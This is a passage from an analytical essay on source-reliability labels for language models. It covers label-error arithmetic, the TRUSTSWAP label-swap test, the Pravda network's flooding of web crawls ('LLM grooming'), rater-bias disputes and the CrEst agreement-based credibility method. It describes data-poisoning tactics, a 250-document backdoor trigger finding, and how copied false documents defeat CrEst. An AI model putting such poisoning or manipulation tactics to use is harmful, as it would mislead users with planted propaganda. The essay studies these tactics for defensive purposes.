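Ahdritz and Kleiman attribute the problem to pretraining on text without metadata and suggest metadata conditioning as a remedy. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare models trained with and without source labels.

Post-training could produce much the same behaviour, as Guo and colleagues showed with a very small model trained from scratch on invented questions. The model first learned to follow hints from an informative source and ignore those from an uninformative one. When they then rewarded it equally for following either, the uninformative source began to sway its answers, though less than the informative one did. Human raters who prefer agreeable answers might have a similar effect on an assistant. Guo and colleagues offer this only as a possible cause, since they had no access to the training histories of Qwen and Gemma.

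Guan gives two possible explanations for the line models draw between science and religion. Religious writing often treats mystery as fitting, and models could learn this in pretraining. The line could also come from later training, in which developers teach assistants to be respectful about faith. The pattern appeared in models from five developers, so no single company is responsible for it, but the models' behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Comparing pretrained models with their finished versions would help.

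Zhang and colleagues' rule about weighing evidence greatly increased a model's use of track records without changing its parameters, so a low score may reflect the prompt more than either stage of training.

A high score would not settle how training had treated the sources either. Most of these tests use invented facts so that the model's existing beliefs don't affect the result. A model could discount every forum post in a prompt and still hold false beliefs it absorbed from the same forum in pretraining. To study how the treatment of sources in training relates to their treatment in a prompt, researchers could use pairs of models that differ only in whether their pretraining text carried source labels, such as those Gao and colleagues trained. They could give both models these reading tests, then put both through identical post-training and test them again.

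## When reliability labels are wrong, forged or disputed

To train a model with reliability labels, someone has to rate the sources. Raters make mistakes, propagandists set up new sites faster than anyone can rate them, and publishers with low ratings accuse the raters of bias, so a developer who labels a whole corpus has to deal with all three problems.

### What a wrong label costs

The earlier arithmetic used a witness who affirms a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.1, for a likelihood ratio of 8. An unreliable source might affirm a claim half the time whether or not it is true. Its ratio is 1, so its word adds nothing. Suppose that a share $a$ of the sources labelled "reliable" are like the first witness and the rest are like the second. A report from a source with that label then has a likelihood ratio of

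$$\frac{0.8a + 0.5(1-a)}{0.1a + 0.5(1-a)}$$

If the label is right 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.77/0.14, or 5.5. A report that would have raised the probability of a claim from 0.1 to 0.47 then raises it only to 0.38. The mistaken labels slightly reduce the share of true claims that the labelled sources affirm, from 80 to 77 per cent, but raise the share of false claims they affirm from 10 to 14 per cent. A good source is valuable mainly because it seldom affirms a falsehood, so a few bad sources under the same label make its reports much weaker evidence.

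The 90 per cent is the share of sources labelled "reliable" that are in fact reliable, which is different from the rater's success rate. Suppose only one site in five is reliable and a rater classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. Out of 100 sites, the rater will label 18 good ones and 8 bad ones "reliable". The label is right for 69 per cent of the sites that carry it, and the ratio drops to 3.2.

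A good source that a rater wrongly calls unreliable loses almost all its influence. If the label "unreliable" is also right 90 per cent of the time, a reader should give every source with that label a likelihood ratio of about 1.15, including the one in ten that are mislabelled and deserve a ratio of 8.

Errors that many labels share are worse than scattered ones. Suppose several sources labelled "reliable" affirm the same claim, which starts with a probability of 0.1, and each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The labels might be wrong independently, or they might all be right or all wrong because the rater judged every source by the same test. In the worst case, the mislabelled sources also repeat one another.

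| Labelled sources that affirm the claim | Labels wrong independently | Labels all right or all wrong | Labels all right or all wrong, and bad sources repeat one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 10 | over 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

A reader who assumes that the errors are independent will be nearly certain of the claim after ten reports, even though the evidence may justify a probability of only 0.25. The values in the last column fall because unanimity suggests copying. Ten honest sources that each affirm a true claim 80 per cent of the time would all affirm it only about one time in nine, whereas sources that copy one another always agree.

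Shared errors are also harder for a model to detect in training. In the small fine-tuning experiments, models relied on a tag more when it was right more often, so scattered mistakes should make a model rely on the label slightly less on every subject. But a label that is right 99 per cent of the time overall can still be wrong about every site on one subject. The model would then rely on the label for that subject too, because of its good overall record.

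### When the labels change and the evidence does not

Even a correct label can have too much influence on a verdict. Su, Yang and Zhang introduced a test of this, called TRUSTSWAP, in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (September 2026). Each of its 1,584 claims comes with retrieved texts, and each text has its source's name and a trust label. The team took the labels from Media Bias/Fact Check (a website that rates news outlets), a hand-made list of about 150 sites, and rules about the endings of web addresses.

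The model classifies the texts as supporting the claim, refuting it or being insufficient. It also outputs a confidence score and whether to search for more evidence. The researchers then swap the "high" and "low" labels, leave every text and source name unchanged, and run the model again. They count a verdict as confident if its score was at least 0.7 before or after the swap.

Confidence and search requests changed as intended in 49 of 50 comparisons. When reliability labels were lowered, the models' confidence fell and they requested searches more often. But many of their verdicts also changed. The figures below come from the largest set of claims.

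| Model | Confident verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 7.6% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 8.9% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning that included exchanged labels | 7.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 10.5% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 15.0% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning that included exchanged labels | 14.7% |
| Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model | 20.3% |

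In one example, two figures from ice.gov, the website of the US immigration enforcement agency, supported a claim that the agency had removed thousands of gang members. When the site's reliability label was changed from high to low, the model's verdict became that the evidence was insufficient. In another example, raising the label on a single Facebook page switched the verdict from "supports" to "refutes", and the model's confidence was 95 per cent both times.

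Su and colleagues hold that the texts alone should decide the verdict and that labels should affect only confidence and searching, mainly because labels can be wrong or out of date and an attacker might change them without touching the texts. Historians would not accept this as a general rule. If two witnesses contradict each other and their track records are swapped, the historian's conclusion should change too, as Zhang and colleagues assumed in their test of track records. It is also reasonable to withdraw a verdict when its only trusted source turns out to be untrustworthy, and such changes to or from "insufficient" made up 60 to 87 per cent of all verdict changes.

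Full reversals are harder to justify. If the sources for a claim become less reliable, its probability should fall back towards where it started, but not past that point. For the smaller model after reinforcement learning, 74 per cent of reversals occurred when the exchange only lowered labels. A few of these might still be reasonable, because some sets also contained unlabelled texts that could have supported the opposite conclusion.

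The reward in the reinforcement learning was not based on trust labels. But in the 311 training claims, "refutes" was the right answer whenever a source had a low label, so the model could score well by using the label as a shortcut. Su and colleagues tried to fix this by training on every claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the exchanged ones, while keeping the correct verdict the same. In the smaller model, this cut the number of changed verdicts by between 7 and 35 per cent in four of six settings, without reducing accuracy or how much the model's confidence responded to the labels. It also helped when the researchers removed the labels, which the training had not covered. It did not reduce reversals, and it had no detectable effect on the larger model.

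Stating the rule in the prompt backfired, and the smaller trained model changed 20 per cent of its verdicts instead of 8.9 per cent, nearly always to or from "insufficient". The prompt also advised the model not to commit itself on low-trust evidence alone, which probably explains most of the increase.

### The Pravda network

A propagandist can get around reliability labels without tampering with them. They can invent a respectable-looking web address, which a model trained with such labels follows as readily as a real one, or publish so much from so many new sites that the raters cannot keep up.

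The Pravda network is the best-known attempt at this. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, its sites, about 150 in all, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites look independent but republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read them. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. Researchers therefore suspect that the articles are meant for web crawlers, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

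In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 34 per cent of answers, debunked it in 48 per cent and gave no useful answer in 18 per cent. NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots. It also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it had an interest in finding a problem.

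*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, soon qualified this result. The study, run from Manchester and Bern in April 2025, put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda site to support a false claim. The study also criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged the story as disinformation.

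All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came in response to very specific prompts about details that hardly anyone else had covered. The researchers conclude that the problem is data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material, and that deliberate grooming has little to do with it. But the two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist gains most by flooding subjects that others neglect, and the researchers note that someone can create a void on purpose. The chatbots also handled the sites poorly when they cited them without endorsing the claim, presenting Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports" in about a third of those answers.

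Both audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so neither could show whether the propaganda had entered the models' training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked for it in the web archive Common Crawl. It found 37 English-language Pravda articles there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Those articles are a tiny share of the about two billion pages in each monthly crawl, but their share of the pages on the disputed subject matters more. If the training data contain 30 copies of a false story about an obscure laboratory and 10 honest reports, plain training pushes the model towards giving the false version a probability of 75 per cent.

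DFRLab then gave the pretrained 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model the opening sentence of an article about Ukrainian laboratories by RT, a Russian state broadcaster. The model completed the article, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, almost word for word. The researchers could not do the same for Pravda, because most of its articles appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends. They also failed to extract anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so a page can be archived without the model learning it. Even a model that can recite an article may treat its claims as false.

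DFRLab cites a 2025 finding that 250 malicious documents are enough to compromise a large model. The documents in that experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much easier than overriding what a model learns about a subject from other documents.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model for European languages whose developers removed the large Pravda network's known sites from the training data. However, the network keeps adding new sites, as NewsGuard pointed out in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. Its claims also reach respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network as a source. Labelling Wikipedia as reliable would then label those claims as reliable too.

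For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the marked results, because mainstream sites carried such material too. Judging the text itself worked better, but the best language model scored only 0.73 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Smaller models often mistook pages that discussed a narrative for pages that endorsed it.

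### How raters reach their verdicts

Most reliability labels come from a few rating projects. One of them, NewsGuard, employs journalists who score each site out of 100 on nine criteria and ask it for comment before criticising it. Five criteria, worth 75 points, concern credibility, such as whether the site repeatedly publishes false content and whether it corrects errors. The other four concern openness about things such as ownership, advertising and authorship. A site loses 22 points for repeatedly publishing falsehoods, so one that failed only that criterion would still score 78. Such a site tends to fail other criteria too, but the total still combines accuracy with openness.

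Media Bias/Fact Check began as one man's project and now covers over 11,000 sites, according to the banner in its *Media News Daily* (2026). It rates political lean and factual reporting separately, so it can describe a source as both partisan and accurate. Failed fact-checks and poor sourcing lower the factual rating.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of "perennial sources", whose reliability they have discussed repeatedly. Editors debate a source in public, and an experienced editor then sums up the result by weighing the arguments instead of counting votes. The categories run from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which rules out nearly all use. The list records each decision and links to the debate behind it, so readers can check the reasons. It covers only a few hundred sources, and the editors judge them only for use in an encyclopedia.

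Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High Level of Correspondence Across Different News Domain Quality Rating Sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly. They then combined the ratings into a single score for each of 11,520 sites, filling in missing ratings with statistical estimates. Lühring and colleagues (2025) examined NewsGuard's database and found its ratings fairly stable since 2022. They warned against reducing the scores to "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy", because sites just above and just below the cut-off may hardly differ.

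Agreement between raters is weaker evidence than it looks, because raters often rely on the same fact-checks and share professional standards. If several raters lower a site's score because one fact-checker found a mistake, their scores together count as only one piece of evidence for that mistake.

Models also learn reputations for news outlets that resemble the raters' verdicts. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested models that accept images. They showed each model screenshots of the same news articles under eight different mastheads and asked whether each came from a credible source. The main model's ranking of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, though with so few outlets the true correlation could be much lower. The model overrated the *Daily Mail*, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates low. A reputable masthead also outweighed signs of poor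 sourcing in the article. But the researchers asked about the source, not the article, so the model had some reason to answer from the name.

When a developer includes raters' labels in a corpus, the labels for famous outlets may add little to what a model would learn anyway. Labels would help most for obscure sites, which raters have checked least.

### Charges of political bias

American conservatives accuse the raters of favouring the left. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, now chair of the Federal Communications Commission, called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, who became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts against conservative and independent media, and that it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". NewsGuard replies that its criteria are public and apolitical, and that outlets across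 the political spectrum have complained about their ratings. In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, objecting that Wikipedia's list rated left-leaning outlets more favourably. Defenders of the list usually say that volunteers make the decisions in the open and can reopen them.

A lower average rating for conservative sites would not prove that raters are biased, because the sites might differ in accuracy. In *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied Twitter users around the 2020 election and found that Trump's supporters shared more links to low-quality sites than Biden's did. The difference remained when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the sites, and even when all the judges were Republicans. This is good evidence that professional raters' politics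 do not explain the whole gap, but it does not establish that any particular site's rating is fair. The judges also rated outlets by reputation, without checking claims.

The dispute has since gone to court, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. In May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records of its ratings, methods and communications going back to 2018. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages but objected to further demands. In February 2026 it sued, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its journalism. In March the FTC refused to withdraw the order and denied retaliating.

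The FTC also acted through advertising agencies, which use such ratings to decide where to place advertisements. In September 2025 it approved Omnicom's purchase of a rival on the condition that the merged company not withhold advertising on political or ideological grounds unless an individual client asked it to (FTC, 2025). In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) calls the condition a blacklist because it effectively prevents Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. In April 2026 the FTC reached a settlement with three more agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, that covers decisions based on an outlet's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" as well as its politics. The FTC then dropped its demand for records, saying the settlement had made them unnecessary.

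NewsGuard continued the case because the restrictions on the agencies remained. A judge refused to suspend them during the case, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and an appeals court heard arguments on 6 October 2026, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). No ruling had appeared by early December.

None of these measures regulates the labels in a training corpus, but a developer who uses a commercial rater's scores becomes involved in the dispute over that rater. In July 2026 the FTC was also collecting comments on a proposed policy statement about the accuracy of AI systems' answers. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argues that the agency wants a way to punish answers it considers too left-wing.

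### Whose writing looks reliable

Automatic quality scores avoid some of these arguments because nobody has to judge a named publisher, but they can still disadvantage whole groups of writers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used to select web pages for GPT-3. The filter scores a page by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. They applied it to articles from US high-school newspapers.

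The filter was more likely to rate school newspapers as high quality if they came from larger schools or from schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas. A student's report on a school play may be equally accurate in a rich suburb and a poor rural county, so the filter was selecting for something other than accuracy. The researchers also found that its scores did not match the factual reliability of news sources or literary acclaim. They argue that choosing any body of text as the standard for good writing favours the people who write that way.

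Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes a related wrong, testimonial injustice, in which people disbelieve a speaker out of prejudice. Her main example comes from *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where an all-white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man, despite clear evidence that he is telling the truth. She also describes a form in which people with relevant knowledge are never asked.

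A filter resembles this second form because it removes what people wrote before the model can learn from it. The filter isn't prejudiced in the ordinary sense, and Fricker does not count a hearer's honest mistake as an injustice. But its designers chose the examples of good writing it relies on, and once they learn whose writing that choice excludes, keeping it is no longer an innocent mistake. A low rating based on a publisher's checked record of falsehoods is different, because the publisher's own conduct justifies it.

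*TildeOpen LLM* describes filtering Russian-language data by topic as well as by site. The developers reasoned that Russian law suppresses other views on certain subjects, so agreement among pages on those subjects reflects state control instead of independent judgement. A historian would discount the pages for the same reason. But Russian-speaking journalists in exile write about the same subjects, often at some risk, and a filter on language and topic removes their work too unless the developers make an exception.

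### One grade for a whole outlet

A single label for an outlet would mislead readers even if the rater were accurate and unbiased. Suppose half of a site's pages are about engine repair, with a likelihood ratio of 8 (0.8/0.1), and half are about vaccines, with a ratio of 1 (0.5/0.5). The ratio for the whole site is then 0.65/0.30, or about 2.2. A reader who uses that figure gives the repair advice about a quarter of the weight it deserves and gives the vaccine claims more than twice as much as they deserve.

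Reliability also varies within an outlet. A newspaper's court reporter may have sat through the trial while a colleague rewrites a press release. The mainstream sites that carried propaganda in Tonneau and colleagues' study are another example. An outlet's label may be accurate on average and still mislead a reader about a particular page.

Reliability labels could also favour one side of a moral or political argument. Suppose two newspapers are equally accurate, but one argues for abolishing inheritance tax and the other for raising it. If only the first is labelled "reliable", perhaps because it corrects its mistakes more promptly, the label also covers its editorials. A model that learned more from text labelled reliable might absorb the editorials' priorities along with the news, though no experiment has shown this happening. If it did, the developer would have endorsed one side of the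 tax argument without meaning to.

Grading the editorials separately does not help, because a rater can check their facts but has no independent test for moral conclusions. A developer who calls an editorial's moral position reliable is therefore agreeing with it. A label that gives the author and date and identifies the text as opinion avoids this, because both sides of the argument can accept it.

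### Labels that show disagreement and doubt

One remedy is to attach several raters' verdicts to a document instead of a single combined score. Suppose that half of all sites are reliable and that two raters are each right 90 per cent of the time. If they work independently and both call a site reliable, they are right 98.8 per cent of the time, and a report from the site has a likelihood ratio of 7.6. If the second rater copies the first, the ratio is 5.5, the same as with one rater. If they disagree, the ratio is 2.2, and a reader who sees both verdicts knows that the site is in dispute. A reader who sees only a combined score of "medium" can't know this, because the score could also mean that both raters thought the site mediocre.

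Showing several raters' verdicts also makes it harder for one rater's politics to determine how a source is judged. But it protects only against errors that the raters don't share, so adding a rater from a different country or political tradition would help more than adding another with the same training. A developer would still have to decide which raters to include, since a propaganda network could set up its own rating service.

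Giving a site a separate label for each topic addresses the problem of the engine-repair site. Wikipedia's editors already treat Fox News, for example, as less reliable on politics and science than on other news. But each label then rests on less evidence. If a rater has checked 20 of a site's claims and they are divided evenly among five topics, each topic has only four.

A reliability label is more useful if it also states how uncertain its score is. A site that was right in 9 of 10 checked claims has the same score as one that was right in 900 of 1,000. If every accuracy was equally likely beforehand, there is a 95 per cent probability that the first site's true accuracy lies between 59 and 98 per cent, and the same probability that the second's lies between 88 and 92. A label that included the counts would preserve this difference and let others check and update the figures. It would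 also make disputes more specific, because a publisher could contest a particular claim instead of the rater's motives.

A model might not make good use of such a label. Some finished models respond well to a stated track record, while others nearly ignore it. In pretraining, a model would have to learn what the numbers mean from the text that follows them. Fan and colleagues' fine-grained quality scores helped partly just by sorting documents into smaller groups.

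A developer can also limit how many statements it has to judge. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would do this by treating most text only as a record of who said what, although somebody would still have to choose which databases count as fact.

### Judging documents by their agreement

*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the credibility of retrieved documents without raters, by measuring how well the documents agree with one another. A program converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The method assumes that a credible document's embedding lies close to that of a hypothetical, ideal true document.

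Nobody has the true document, but three retrieved documents are enough to estimate how far away each one is. Write $\delta_{ij}$ for the expected squared distance between documents $i$ and $j$. If the documents' errors are unrelated, this equals the sum of their squared distances from the truth, $e_i + e_j$. Three documents give three such equations, and solving them gives

$$e_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik} - \delta_{jk}\right)$$

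The credibility score is $1/e_i$. Suppose documents A and B are good, with errors of 1 each, and C is poor, with an error of 4. The distance between A and B is 2, and the distance from each of them to C is 5. The formula correctly returns errors of 1, 1 and 4.

Now suppose that A and B are copies of one false report, each with an error of 4, while C is an accurate document with an error of 1. The distance between A and B is 0, and each is still 5 from C. The formula gives A and B an error of 0, which means perfect credibility, and gives C an error of 5. It rates the false copies above the accurate document because copying breaks its assumption that errors are unrelated.

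Adila and colleagues acknowledge a broader form of this weakness. When more than half the documents are unreliable and resemble one another, the method may rate them highly. They argue that this seldom happens, citing an analysis of search results from 2016, before the Pravda network existed. But the network exploits data voids, and on those subjects most of the retrieved pages could be copies.

The method did improve answers on ordinary questions. The researchers put the scores in the prompt as labels such as "low credibility", ran the model several times with scores from different embedding programs, and chose the answer closest to the rest. With Mistral 7B, a small open model, this raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points on four sets of short questions. With Gemma 7B, another small model, it lowered accuracy by 4 points on one of the four sets.

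They also replaced the correct answer with a wrong one in 20 to 80 per cent of the documents that contained it. They reported that the method held up better than a rival that asks the model to reason about each document. This test alters documents individually, which is different from supplying many copies of one story. Part of the benefit may come from relevance, since a page about the wrong subject will lie far from the others even if it is accurate.

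Agreement between documents becomes useful again if a developer can first find out which ones share an origin. A developer who knows that the Pravda sites all republish the same state media can count them as one source. Raters' records of who owns a site would help, as would comparing passages and publication dates. These labels describe a document's origin, and people who disagree about whether a source is reliable can often still agree on who owns it.
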